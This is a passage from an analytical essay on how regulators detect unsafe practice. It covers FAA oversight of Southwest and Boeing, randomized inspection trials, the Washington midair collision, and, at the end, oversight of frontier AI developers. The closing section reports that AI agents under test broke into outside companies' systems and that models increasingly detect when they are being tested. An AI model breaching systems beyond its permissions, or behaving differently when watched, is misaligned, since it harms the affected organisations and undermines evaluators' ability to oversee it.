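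The case against them rests largely on later events at Southwest. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) followed a hotline complaint in early 2018 and the accident on Southwest Flight 1380 that April, in which an engine failed and a passenger died. Southwest had regularly given its pilots wrong figures for their aircraft's weight and balance, which crews need for a safe takeoff. It had also bought 88 used aircraft, many from foreign airlines, and put them into service without making sure that they met American standards. Those aircraft had carried 17.2 million passengers on more than 150,000 flights.

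Checking that one of these used aircraft meets the standards normally takes three to four weeks. According to Courthouse News, people hired by Southwest to approve the aircraft cleared 71 of them in one day. The FAA also used this form of delegation with manufacturers. AirlineRatings' *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk* reported that when the FAA learned of the problems with the used aircraft and the weight figures, it let Southwest keep flying because it accepted the airline's argument that the risks were low.

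A safety management system can weaken a rule by shifting the question from whether the airline complied to how much risk its noncompliance adds. An inspector can easily check whether an aircraft has had a required inspection. But when the question is how much risk a missed inspection adds, the airline has more data and more experts than the inspector, as well as a financial interest in the answer. The FAA's inspectors could still have challenged Southwest's assessment, but Claims Journal's *FAA's Oversight of Southwest Airlines Slammed by Watchdog* (2020) reported that they had not evaluated whether the airline's safety system dealt with its risks. They had therefore relaxed their check on compliance without properly checking the safety system.

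In a statement quoted in Fronteras Desk's *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines*, Southwest called any suggestion that it would tolerate lower standards "absolutely unfounded" and cited its safety record. The audit did not connect the used aircraft or the weight errors with any crash. But Southwest had also flown the 46 aircraft of 2007 without a crash, even though five of them had cracks. The FAA agreed with the audit's findings and promised to carry out all 11 recommendations.

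FAA employees at the Southwest office had been reporting their concerns since 2018. Some also went to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles disclosures by government employees. The Office required an investigation, and the FAA upheld several of the allegations. Its Southwest office had wrongly accepted several events into a voluntary disclosure programme, including two accidents in 2019. It had also mismanaged its oversight of the weight figures and had let the 88 aircraft fly knowing that the required inspections were incomplete. The Office of Special Counsel reported these findings to the President and Congress in *FAA Rushed Oversight of Accidents Caused by Pilot Error* (2022), fourteen years after the first Southwest hearing, where Congress had also learned from FAA staff that the agency was too lenient with the airline.

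## From 2012: field trials of inspections and auditors

Most of the evidence on how well regulators detect unsafe practice comes from accidents and from before-and-after comparisons, in which other changes may explain an improvement. Comparing inspected organisations with uninspected ones is no more reliable, because inspectors tend to go where something has gone wrong. A workplace that has had an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year even without an inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can be highly inaccurate even when researchers match similar workplaces or adjust for their differences.

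If a regulator chooses at random whom to inspect, the inspected and uninspected groups should differ only by chance and by the inspection itself. Studies published since 2012 have used random or near-random selection to test inspections of workplaces, factories and hospitals.

### Random inspections in California

Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. When David Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, learned of this, he and two colleagues used the random selection as an experiment. According to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*, they compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 eligible ones that inspectors had not visited, and counted injuries using workers' compensation records.

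In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found that inspections lowered injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals, which appear to be on a logarithmic scale, correspond to falls of about 2% to 16% in injuries and 8% to 40% in cost. The inspections almost certainly helped, but the benefit may have been quite small. The Daily Herald reported that the injury figures covered the four years after an inspection, so the effect outlasted the inspection itself. The researchers found no sign that inspected employers lost jobs, sales or creditworthiness.

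Compensation claims are an imperfect measure of injuries, because workers might claim less after an inspection even if they were hurt just as often. But the total cost fell proportionally more than the number of injuries, so the average cost per injury also fell. That is hard to explain if workers had merely stopped claiming for cuts and bruises.

The trial could not show why injuries fell. Inspectors may have found hazards that managers didn't know about, or managers may have fixed hazards they already knew about once a fine became a real possibility. Michael Toffel, one of the researchers, said they wanted more data to find out. The difference is important for a regulator trying to detect hidden practice, because only the first explanation involves detection.

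### Who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, the most polluting factories had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper: a team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

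Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two regions and assigned about half of them at random to new rules for two years. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
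- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

For the last part, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings across plants, and averaged the results across pollutants. A score of zero meant the auditor agreed with the repeat readings on average, and a negative score meant he had made plants look cleaner than they were. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Under the formula as written, a reading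 that is too high can cancel one that is too low, so auditors lose more pay for consistent bias than for careless work.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules and found that the ordinary audits were misleading. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat measurements, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

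The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80% (the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 31 points). Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations where it was randomly assigned and centrally paid, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. But the improvement was incomplete. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of soot readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

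About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their discharges into water. This result is less secure than the one about reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was barely distinguishable from zero. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. In practice, the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little reason to spend money on getting below.

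The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show whether central payment alone would have worked, and there are good reasons to doubt it. If plants still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would still win more business, whoever paid. A randomly assigned auditor could take both the fee and a bribe if nobody repeated his measurements. Even with repeat measurements, he could not afford to do the work at the old low price. The best evidence on any single part concerns the bonus for accuracy, because reported pollution under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonus began. But this compares one year with another, and something else could have changed at the same time.

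The result also depends on having a right answer to compare with. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings, but they might honestly disagree about whether an airline's managers listen to mechanics or whether an AI company's own evaluators were rigorous enough. A bonus for agreement could then lead auditors to guess what the second team will write.

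A second team of inspectors can be informative even without a trial, as when state and federal examiners took turns inspecting the same banks. American hospitals can qualify for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, by passing a private accreditor's inspection. State inspectors revisit a sample of these hospitals each year. GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) found that the accreditor had failed to identify most of the hospitals in which state inspectors then found deficiencies. The accreditor replied that this comparison did not fairly measure its overall performance, and GAO agreed that its study had covered only one aspect of that performance.

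### Announced and unannounced visits to hospitals

That accreditor, now called the Joint Commission, switched to unannounced visits in 2006. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, it switched because it believed this was the right thing to do, and later studies of hospital performance did not clearly show whether the change helped. A small Australian pilot suggested that more hospitals would fail if inspectors gave little notice, but it compared their results with those from their own earlier inspections, when other conditions may also have differed.

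Denmark ran the first national randomised trial between August 2014 and March 2015, in 23 of its 30 public hospitals (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*). Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before it. The inspectors came then to 11 hospitals, chosen at random, and about three months early to the other 12. Teams of one doctor and one nurse, also assigned at random, checked 113 indicators in each department they visited and recorded about 16,200 results.

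Hospitals that had no warning met the standard on 96.0% of checks, compared with 96.5% for the others. After adjustment, compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower without warning, with a 95% interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The researchers had expected surprise visits to double the failure rate from 5% to 10%. The trial ruled out an effect that large, but not a smaller one that a regulator might still care about. Announced visits found failures in 3.5% of checks, so a 2.5-point difference would mean that surprise visits found about 70% more.

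A bigger problem is that the hospitals had little reason to hide poor practice. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed with them that the results would stay private and would not affect their accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. Danish doctors were already complaining about the paperwork that inspections caused. Managers were rumoured to have agreed to do nothing special, but the researchers could not confirm this. Even in normal years, a poor result in Denmark brought no formal penalty beyond publication. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a company that could lose its licence or a large contract. Australian authorities, by contrast, required short-notice inspections for all hospitals after their own trial in 2017.

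American hospitals have much more to lose, since poor performers can face penalties, lose their accreditation or have to close. The Joint Commission visits without warning every 18 to 36 months, so the week of a visit is close to random for patients. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) uses this timing to study 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compares about 245,000 Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week with 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before or after it.

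Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for the patients' health and background, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.22). If inspections caused the difference, they prevented about 290 deaths, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 540. The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points, but very uncertain.

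The improvement disappeared soon after the inspectors left. Miller points out in *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard's account of the study, that it also did not show up clearly in the things inspectors check, such as hospital infections. The researchers suggested that doctors and nurses pay more attention when someone is watching, but they had no direct measure of attention. The improvement might instead have come from staff postponing meetings or having more senior colleagues on the wards.

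Whatever the cause, these inspectors saw hospitals at slightly better than their usual standard, even though the visits were unannounced. This supports Bob Baron's impression that organisations work most carefully while auditors are present. LOSA reduces that effect by promising anonymity and no punishment, but an inspector who can close a hospital cannot make those promises.

The effect might also help explain the Danish result, though neither study tested this. If staff take more care as soon as inspectors arrive, inspectors will see much the same behaviour on the wards whether or not they announced the visit, and arriving unannounced will help them find only problems that take longer to fix, such as missing training or a backlog of unread test results.

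### Using data to decide whom to inspect

A regulator with too few inspectors wants to send them where they are most likely to find problems. England's Care Quality Commission (CQC) had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 hospitals, care homes and other providers. According to *Wisdom of patients*, the law required it to choose its inspections by risk, and its budget was due to shrink by 13% by 2019.

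From 2013 the CQC gave each hospital trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, a risk score based on about 150 indicators. The indicators included death rates, waiting times, staff surveys, reports from whistleblowers and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk, and the trust's score was its total as a percentage of the maximum possible. In an invented example, a trust with 9 indicators at risk, 6 at elevated risk and 135 with no evidence of risk would total 9 + 12 = 21 out of a possible 300, or 7%, just enough to put it in the highest of six risk bands.

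Every indicator had equal weight, so an alarming report from a whistleblower could add no more to the score than a very low flu vaccination rate.

The CQC had promised to inspect every trust by July 2016 whatever its score, which made it possible to check the predictions. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the scores with the results of 103 inspections by large teams of specialists. They counted the top three bands as high risk, and a rating of "requires improvement" or "inadequate" as poor performance:

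| Risk score | Trusts performing well | Trusts performing poorly |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11 | 39 |
| Low | 10 | 43 |

The score was right in 49 of 103 cases, or 48%. Poor performance was slightly more common among low-risk trusts (81%) than among high-risk ones (78%). Predicting poor performance for every trust would have been right 80% of the time.

The score did somewhat better at identifying the 13 trusts that inspectors rated inadequate, the worst rating. Six of them were among the 27 trusts in the top risk band. A random selection of 27 trusts would have included three or four on average, but with so few cases the difference could easily be luck. A regulator that inspected only the top band would have missed the other seven inadequate trusts.

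Griffiths and colleagues could not say why the score failed. Weighting all the indicators equally may have obscured the useful ones, and one dangerous ward can go unnoticed in figures for a whole trust. The inspectors' ratings may also have been unreliable, in which case the study was testing the score against a faulty standard. The CQC may have brought forward inspections of trusts it had other reasons to worry about, which could have biased the comparison either way. The researchers suggested that machine learning might find a more informative combination of indicators. If that failed, they thought the CQC might do better to inspect every trust in turn or choose trusts at random.

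This matters for the NRC and the FAA, which also send inspectors where they judge the risk to be highest. Their judgements may be much more accurate than the CQC's score, but a regulator that inspects only where it expects trouble can't tell how much it is missing elsewhere. To find out, it needs to inspect some organisations it considers low-risk. If it chooses them at random, it can also measure the effect of inspections, as the California study did.

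### Frequent harms and rare disasters

These studies agree most clearly that incentives matter. Auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when the factory could no longer choose or pay them and someone might repeat their work. Hospitals and workplaces did better when visited by inspectors with enforcement powers. When a poor result had no consequences, as in the Danish trial, announcing the visit in advance made little difference.

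The evidence conflicts more on how long any benefit lasts. In California, fewer workers were injured over the four years after a single inspection, while in American hospitals the drop in the death rate disappeared within weeks. The difference may arise because physical changes, such as machine guards, stay in place after an inspection, while staff may not stay as careful, but neither study recorded what people changed. If so, inspection works better on equipment than on habits, which are the harder problem for regulators.

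All the trials measured common events: injuries, deaths in hospital, readings above a limit. A trial that measured disasters would have to be much larger. Suppose, for illustration, that one organisation in 1,000 has a disaster each year and that a new kind of inspection halves the risk. Researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The California study had about 1,600 years in each group, enough to expect one or two disasters among the uninspected workplaces and perhaps one among the inspected. If the FAA had put half of the 139 airlines it oversaw in 2002 under the new inspections, it would have needed nearly 700 years to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

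A regulator can measure something more frequent instead, but it has to know that the measure is connected to the disaster. At Bedford, skipped control tests would have been a good measure, because the test would have exposed the lock. At Davis-Besse, counting staff injuries would not have helped the NRC find the problem with the reactor lid. A trial can show that an inspection reduces whatever the trial counts, but regulators still depend on accident investigations, near misses and people who know how the work is done to decide what to count.

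## From 2018: Boeing's delegated checks and the near misses at Washington

Regulators depend on people who know how the work is done, and in aircraft manufacturing most of those people work for the manufacturer. The FAA therefore relies on *delegation*, in which a company's own employees carry out checks for the regulator. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and investigators found that the FAA had not understood one of the aircraft's control systems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 because Boeing workers had left out its bolts. A year later an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, where the FAA's data already showed thousands of close encounters.

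### Who checked the 737 MAX

The FAA set up its present delegation scheme in 2009, partly to ease its workload, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Boeing employees known as *unit members* inspect aircraft and judge whether parts that depart from the approved design are acceptable. They can also issue the airworthiness certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery, unless the FAA has kept that power.

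Unit members also check new designs. The manufacturer writes certification plans, each explaining how it will show that one part of the design meets the rules, and the FAA decides which plans to review itself. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the 91 plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing's unit members.

The FAA failed to understand MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from a single sensor. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about this change and let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those staff.

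The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft, published in 2020, describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, while FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. He called the result "catastrophic". Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session but did not report it.

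Boeing had surveyed these employees in 2016. According to the committee, 39% of those who answered had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, but the fear of reporting mattered because the FAA relied on these employees to tell it about problems.

After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

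Delegation has survived because the alternative is expensive. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 therefore kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve each unit member and assign FAA advisers for unit members to consult. Companies face penalties for interfering with unit members and must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS.

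The law has not ended the pressure on Boeing's unit members. In 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not made Boeing describe alleged cases of pressure in enough detail. FAA managers had started a request to give the unit members more functions without knowing that the agency was still investigating such cases. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, alleging among other things that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule (Claims Journal, *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations*, 2025).

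### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a door plug flew out of the side of the aircraft. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upward. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that the bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, about two months before the accident. The plug had moved up by fractions of an inch on previous flights, too little to be noticed in a routine preflight inspection.

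Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to reach faulty rivets, and closed it the next day. Boeing's procedure required them to create a removal record whenever they disturbed an installation that inspectors had already accepted. The record lists the parts taken off, the steps for putting them back and the inspections needed afterwards. Nobody created the record, which should also have prompted an inspection, so nobody inspected the plug after it was closed. No one with experience of opening or closing such a plug was on duty at either time, and none of the workers said they knew who had opened it.

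An FAA inspector was very unlikely to see this happen, but workers had been failing to follow the removal procedure for at least ten years, and both Boeing and the FAA had records of it. Boeing had proposed several remedies, which the FAA accepted, but they did not work. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and the procedure itself, which was long and unclear. It named the FAA's surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause, because inspectors could not tell from the agency's systems that the same fault kept recurring. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the FAA discarded its audit records after five years, so an inspector planning the 2023 audits could have seen only about half of that history. The NTSB has asked the FAA to keep them longer.

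Boeing had expertise on how staff slip away from procedures. *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach* (Xu, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) describes about ten years of the company's work on the subject and cites the Bedford crash. In 2018 five Boeing work teams received training and used a checklist for about six weeks, then reported fewer deviations and had fewer incidents involving them. The paper gives no figures for this trial and mentions no comparison group. The factory projects it describes deal with problems such as workers not using lifting equipment, and none covers removal records.

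### Why more than 300 audits did not reveal the problem

Under its own standards, the FAA had to carry out 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and it carried out more than 300. But final assembly of the 737 and the 787 involves more than 6,800 separate processes. At about 100 audits a year, inspectors would have needed nearly 70 years to check each process once, even if every audit had covered a different process and none had gone to a supplier.

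With so small a sample, the choice of what to inspect matters a great deal. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that inspectors largely chose for themselves, and that new inspectors tended to audit work they already knew. Inspectors rarely came unannounced or outside the weekday day shift, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. Boeing also had data on which areas, shifts and operators at its 787 assembly plant produced the most work that needed redoing. FAA inspectors were not required to ask for this data when they rated the plant's risks, and they did not ask for it.

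The audit database also omitted checks in which inspectors found nothing wrong. If inspectors reported five faults in drilling, the FAA could not tell whether they had checked drilling five times or fifty, so it could not calculate how often drilling went wrong.

After the accident the FAA spent six weeks on a special audit. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits (37%), and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, failed about half of its 13, according to FLYING's *FAA Boeing Audit Illuminates 737 Production Issues*. The FAA counted 97 instances of noncompliance at Boeing. Inspectors did about as many audits in those six weeks as they normally did in a year, and concentrated them on one aircraft. They looked at training, quality control and record-keeping, and they watched people work. At Spirit they saw mechanics check a door seal with a hotel key card and use dish soap to help fit one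 (Popular Science, *Dish soap, hotel key cards, and confusion*), practices that no written record would have shown.

The special audit was probably better than the earlier ones, but the FAA had no failure rate from those audits to compare with the 37%. Inspectors also knew by then roughly where to look. Senator Maria Cantwell told a U.S. Senate hearing that she had asked the FAA a year before the accident for a special audit of Boeing.

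FAA officials disagreed about the agency's earlier oversight. In June 2024 its head, Michael Whitaker, told the Senate that it had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. Two months later another official, Brian Knaup, said at an NTSB hearing that the FAA believed its oversight had been effective, although he conceded that it had since improved. According to Lincoln Daily News, he said the agency now carried out more unannounced audits, had dedicated space for its staff in the Renton and Spirit factories, and investigated more reports from hotlines and whistleblowers. He also said that the FAA had found further unauthorised removals.

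The FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. It had already taken back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022, and inspected each aircraft before delivery. In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General criticised the FAA for having no criteria for returning such powers. In late September 2025 the FAA returned part of them anyway, letting Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. It argued that this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. In October it raised the monthly limit to 42. By the start of 2026 the FAA had moved some of its attention from finished aircraft to production, the stage at which the fault at Renton arose.

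### What Boeing's employees could safely say

In the first five months of 2024 the FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The accident had made news and Congress was holding hearings, so employees may have come forward because they thought someone would finally listen. Boeing's factories are very unlikely to have become ten times more dangerous in that time. If employees had become more willing to report, many of the hazards already existed in 2023, when few people reported them.

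Some of the allegations concerned the FAA's inspections. One employee told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) that Boeing had improperly stored about 60 parts outdoors, including 42 rudders, and had moved about 80% of them out of sight of FAA inspectors. He also alleged that his superiors told staff to cancel records that marked parts as faulty. These are one man's claims, but an inspector who relied on the parts in the yard and the records on file could not have tested either.

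American law gives aviation whistleblowers a remedy after they suffer retaliation. Under a law passed in 2000, an employee who is punished for reporting a safety violation has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The department can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages, while the FAA separately investigates the safety problem. The 2020 law explicitly extended this protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

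NASA conceals the names of pilots who report to it, but whistleblowers who use the 2000 law have usually already suffered retaliation, and getting a remedy can take years. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed a retaliation complaint in January 2017. Boeing denied his claims, and the case was still undecided when he died in March 2024.

The 2020 law also required a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel began work long before the door plug accident and reported in February 2024, after interviewing more than 250 people. It found that employees doubted Boeing's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit members to make interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide whom to lay off first. The panel also found that many employees preferred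 to take concerns to their own managers. Those conversations may leave no record outside the team.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac River past Reagan National Airport, on an FAA helicopter route, while a PSA Airlines regional jet was turning to land on runway 33. The helicopter was above the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard. Even at 200 feet over the river's east bank, the helicopter would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach.

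The controller expected the helicopter crew to watch for the jet and avoid it. Under *visual separation*, a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it. Controllers at this airport otherwise had to keep helicopters and airliners 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so controllers could fit far more aircraft into the same space. The jet was about 6.5 nautical miles away when the controller first mentioned it, and it was one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark. The helicopter's instructor promptly replied that he had it in sight. The cockpit recording indicates that the crew never realised they were about to hit it.

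*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gave Congress the NTSB's analysis of how this had become normal. FAA rules required a crew to see the other aircraft before requesting visual separation. But an Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had seen it, if he knew it was far away. The NTSB thought the instructor on the accident flight had probably picked up the same habit. It cited Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, but this case is closer to Snook's practical drift, because the written rule had not changed.

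Evidence of danger had been accumulating in several places:

| Source of data | What it contained | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA |
| FAA software that flags risky flights | About 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile and 400 vertical feet, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA |
| Cockpit commands to avoid a collision | About 15 a month near the airport, April 2023 to March 2025 | FAA's data-sharing programme; airlines had some for their own flights |
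| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | 85 about close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and the data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 520 on all subjects, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA |

Three kinds of failure kept this evidence from preventing the collision. Sometimes no record existed, as with the bolts at Renton. Sometimes a record existed but nobody examined it properly, and sometimes the FAA received a clear warning and did not act.

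The Army had the fewest records. It did not analyse data from its helicopters' recorders, so it didn't know that its crews routinely flew too high on these routes, partly because of altimeter errors no one had told them about. No pilot in the brigade had filed a hazard report on any subject in the year before the accident. Yet Army pilots told investigators that they felt comfortable raising concerns, so fear of punishment does not explain the lack of reports. Many may not have known there was anything to report, because the crew of a helicopter without its own collision-warning system may never learn that it set off an alarm in an airliner. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off such alarms.

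The tower had also stopped logging when and why supervisors combined controllers' jobs. Supervisors often gave one controller responsibility for both airplanes and helicopters, as they did on the night of the accident. After the FAA dropped the logging requirement in 2023, nobody could easily check how often they did this or whether they had a good reason.

The FAA, by contrast, had plenty of data but looked for the wrong thing in it. Its software produced 874 reports of possible risk around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the staff who reviewed them classified none as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers mainly asked whether anyone had broken a rule. Since visual separation sets no minimum distance, two aircraft could pass dangerously close and still comply. Before the accident, the FAA did not use its radar tracks to count close encounters.

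In the FAA's defence, a close encounter is not always a near miss. Many of the pilots had probably seen each other and were keeping clear as intended, and radar tracks don't show which ones. The agency also had no agreed definition of "too close", so it had no threshold that would have triggered a review. But it could have noticed that encounters clustered where Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. Its own rules also called for an annual review of the helicopter routes, and it couldn't produce any documents showing that anyone had done one here.

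In November 2024, FAA inspectors visiting the tower heard and noted that controllers were telling landing crews that a helicopter had them in sight before the helicopter's pilot had said so. The FAA did not recognise this drift as a sign that controllers were overloaded, but the tower's operations manager later testified that they would "just make it work".

Air traffic staff also gave explicit warnings. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4, and did so again in later years. Members recalled that senior managers did not explain why the FAA had not adopted the proposal. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but it refused, saying that "hotspots" were for hazards on the ground. In 2023 staff at the regional approach control centre asked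 for fewer arrivals per hour, but the request went no higher because it was "too political". On 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts.

The FAA both runs and oversees air traffic control, so controllers who raised these problems were complaining to their own employer. They still filed about 40 voluntary reports a year about this airport, and current controllers said they felt comfortable doing so. Other staff were more afraid. One safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired, and officials at the NTSB's hearing separated managers from their subordinates because they were concerned that the managers were influencing the answers.

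More reporting would have helped the Army, but the FAA needed a threshold at which it had to review its data and a duty to answer the people who warned it. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the Army analyse its helicopters' flight data and that the FAA promptly tell everyone involved in a near miss. It also recommends that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters. Publication would not oblige a manager to answer a controller who wants a route moved, but airlines, pilots and members of Congress could see the same figures as the manager and ask why the controller had received no answer.

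## 2023 to September 2026: what oversight of AI developers checked and what it missed

The FAA had years of radar data on close encounters near Washington, but did not use it to count them until two aircraft had collided. Frontier AI developers also keep detailed records of what their models do, including *transcripts*, which list a model's actions and written reasoning step by step. Until mid-2026, outsiders rarely saw these records and judged the companies mostly by published documents and by tests of models shortly before release.

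In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to search its own transcripts, and Anthropic found that its models had also broken into real organisations' systems.

### Frameworks, risk reports and tests before release

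Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to its list of voluntary commitments. In a *safety framework* like this one, a company says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI has a similar document, the Preparedness Framework. Developers also publish test results for each new model in a *system card*. In February 2026 Anthropic added a *risk report*, due every three to six months, in which it estimates how likely its models are to contribute to particular catastrophes.

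Outside testers, including the non-profit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine some models before release. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now got days instead of weeks, and that they often shared a single capped connection to the model. Companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. Bank examiners at the New York Fed deferred to banks for much the same reason. Chan added that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes it hard to know how they would behave otherwise.

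Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should test it during those stages.

### What the laws require

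The first laws on frontier AI mostly made these voluntary practices mandatory. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and must regularly summarize for the state any catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

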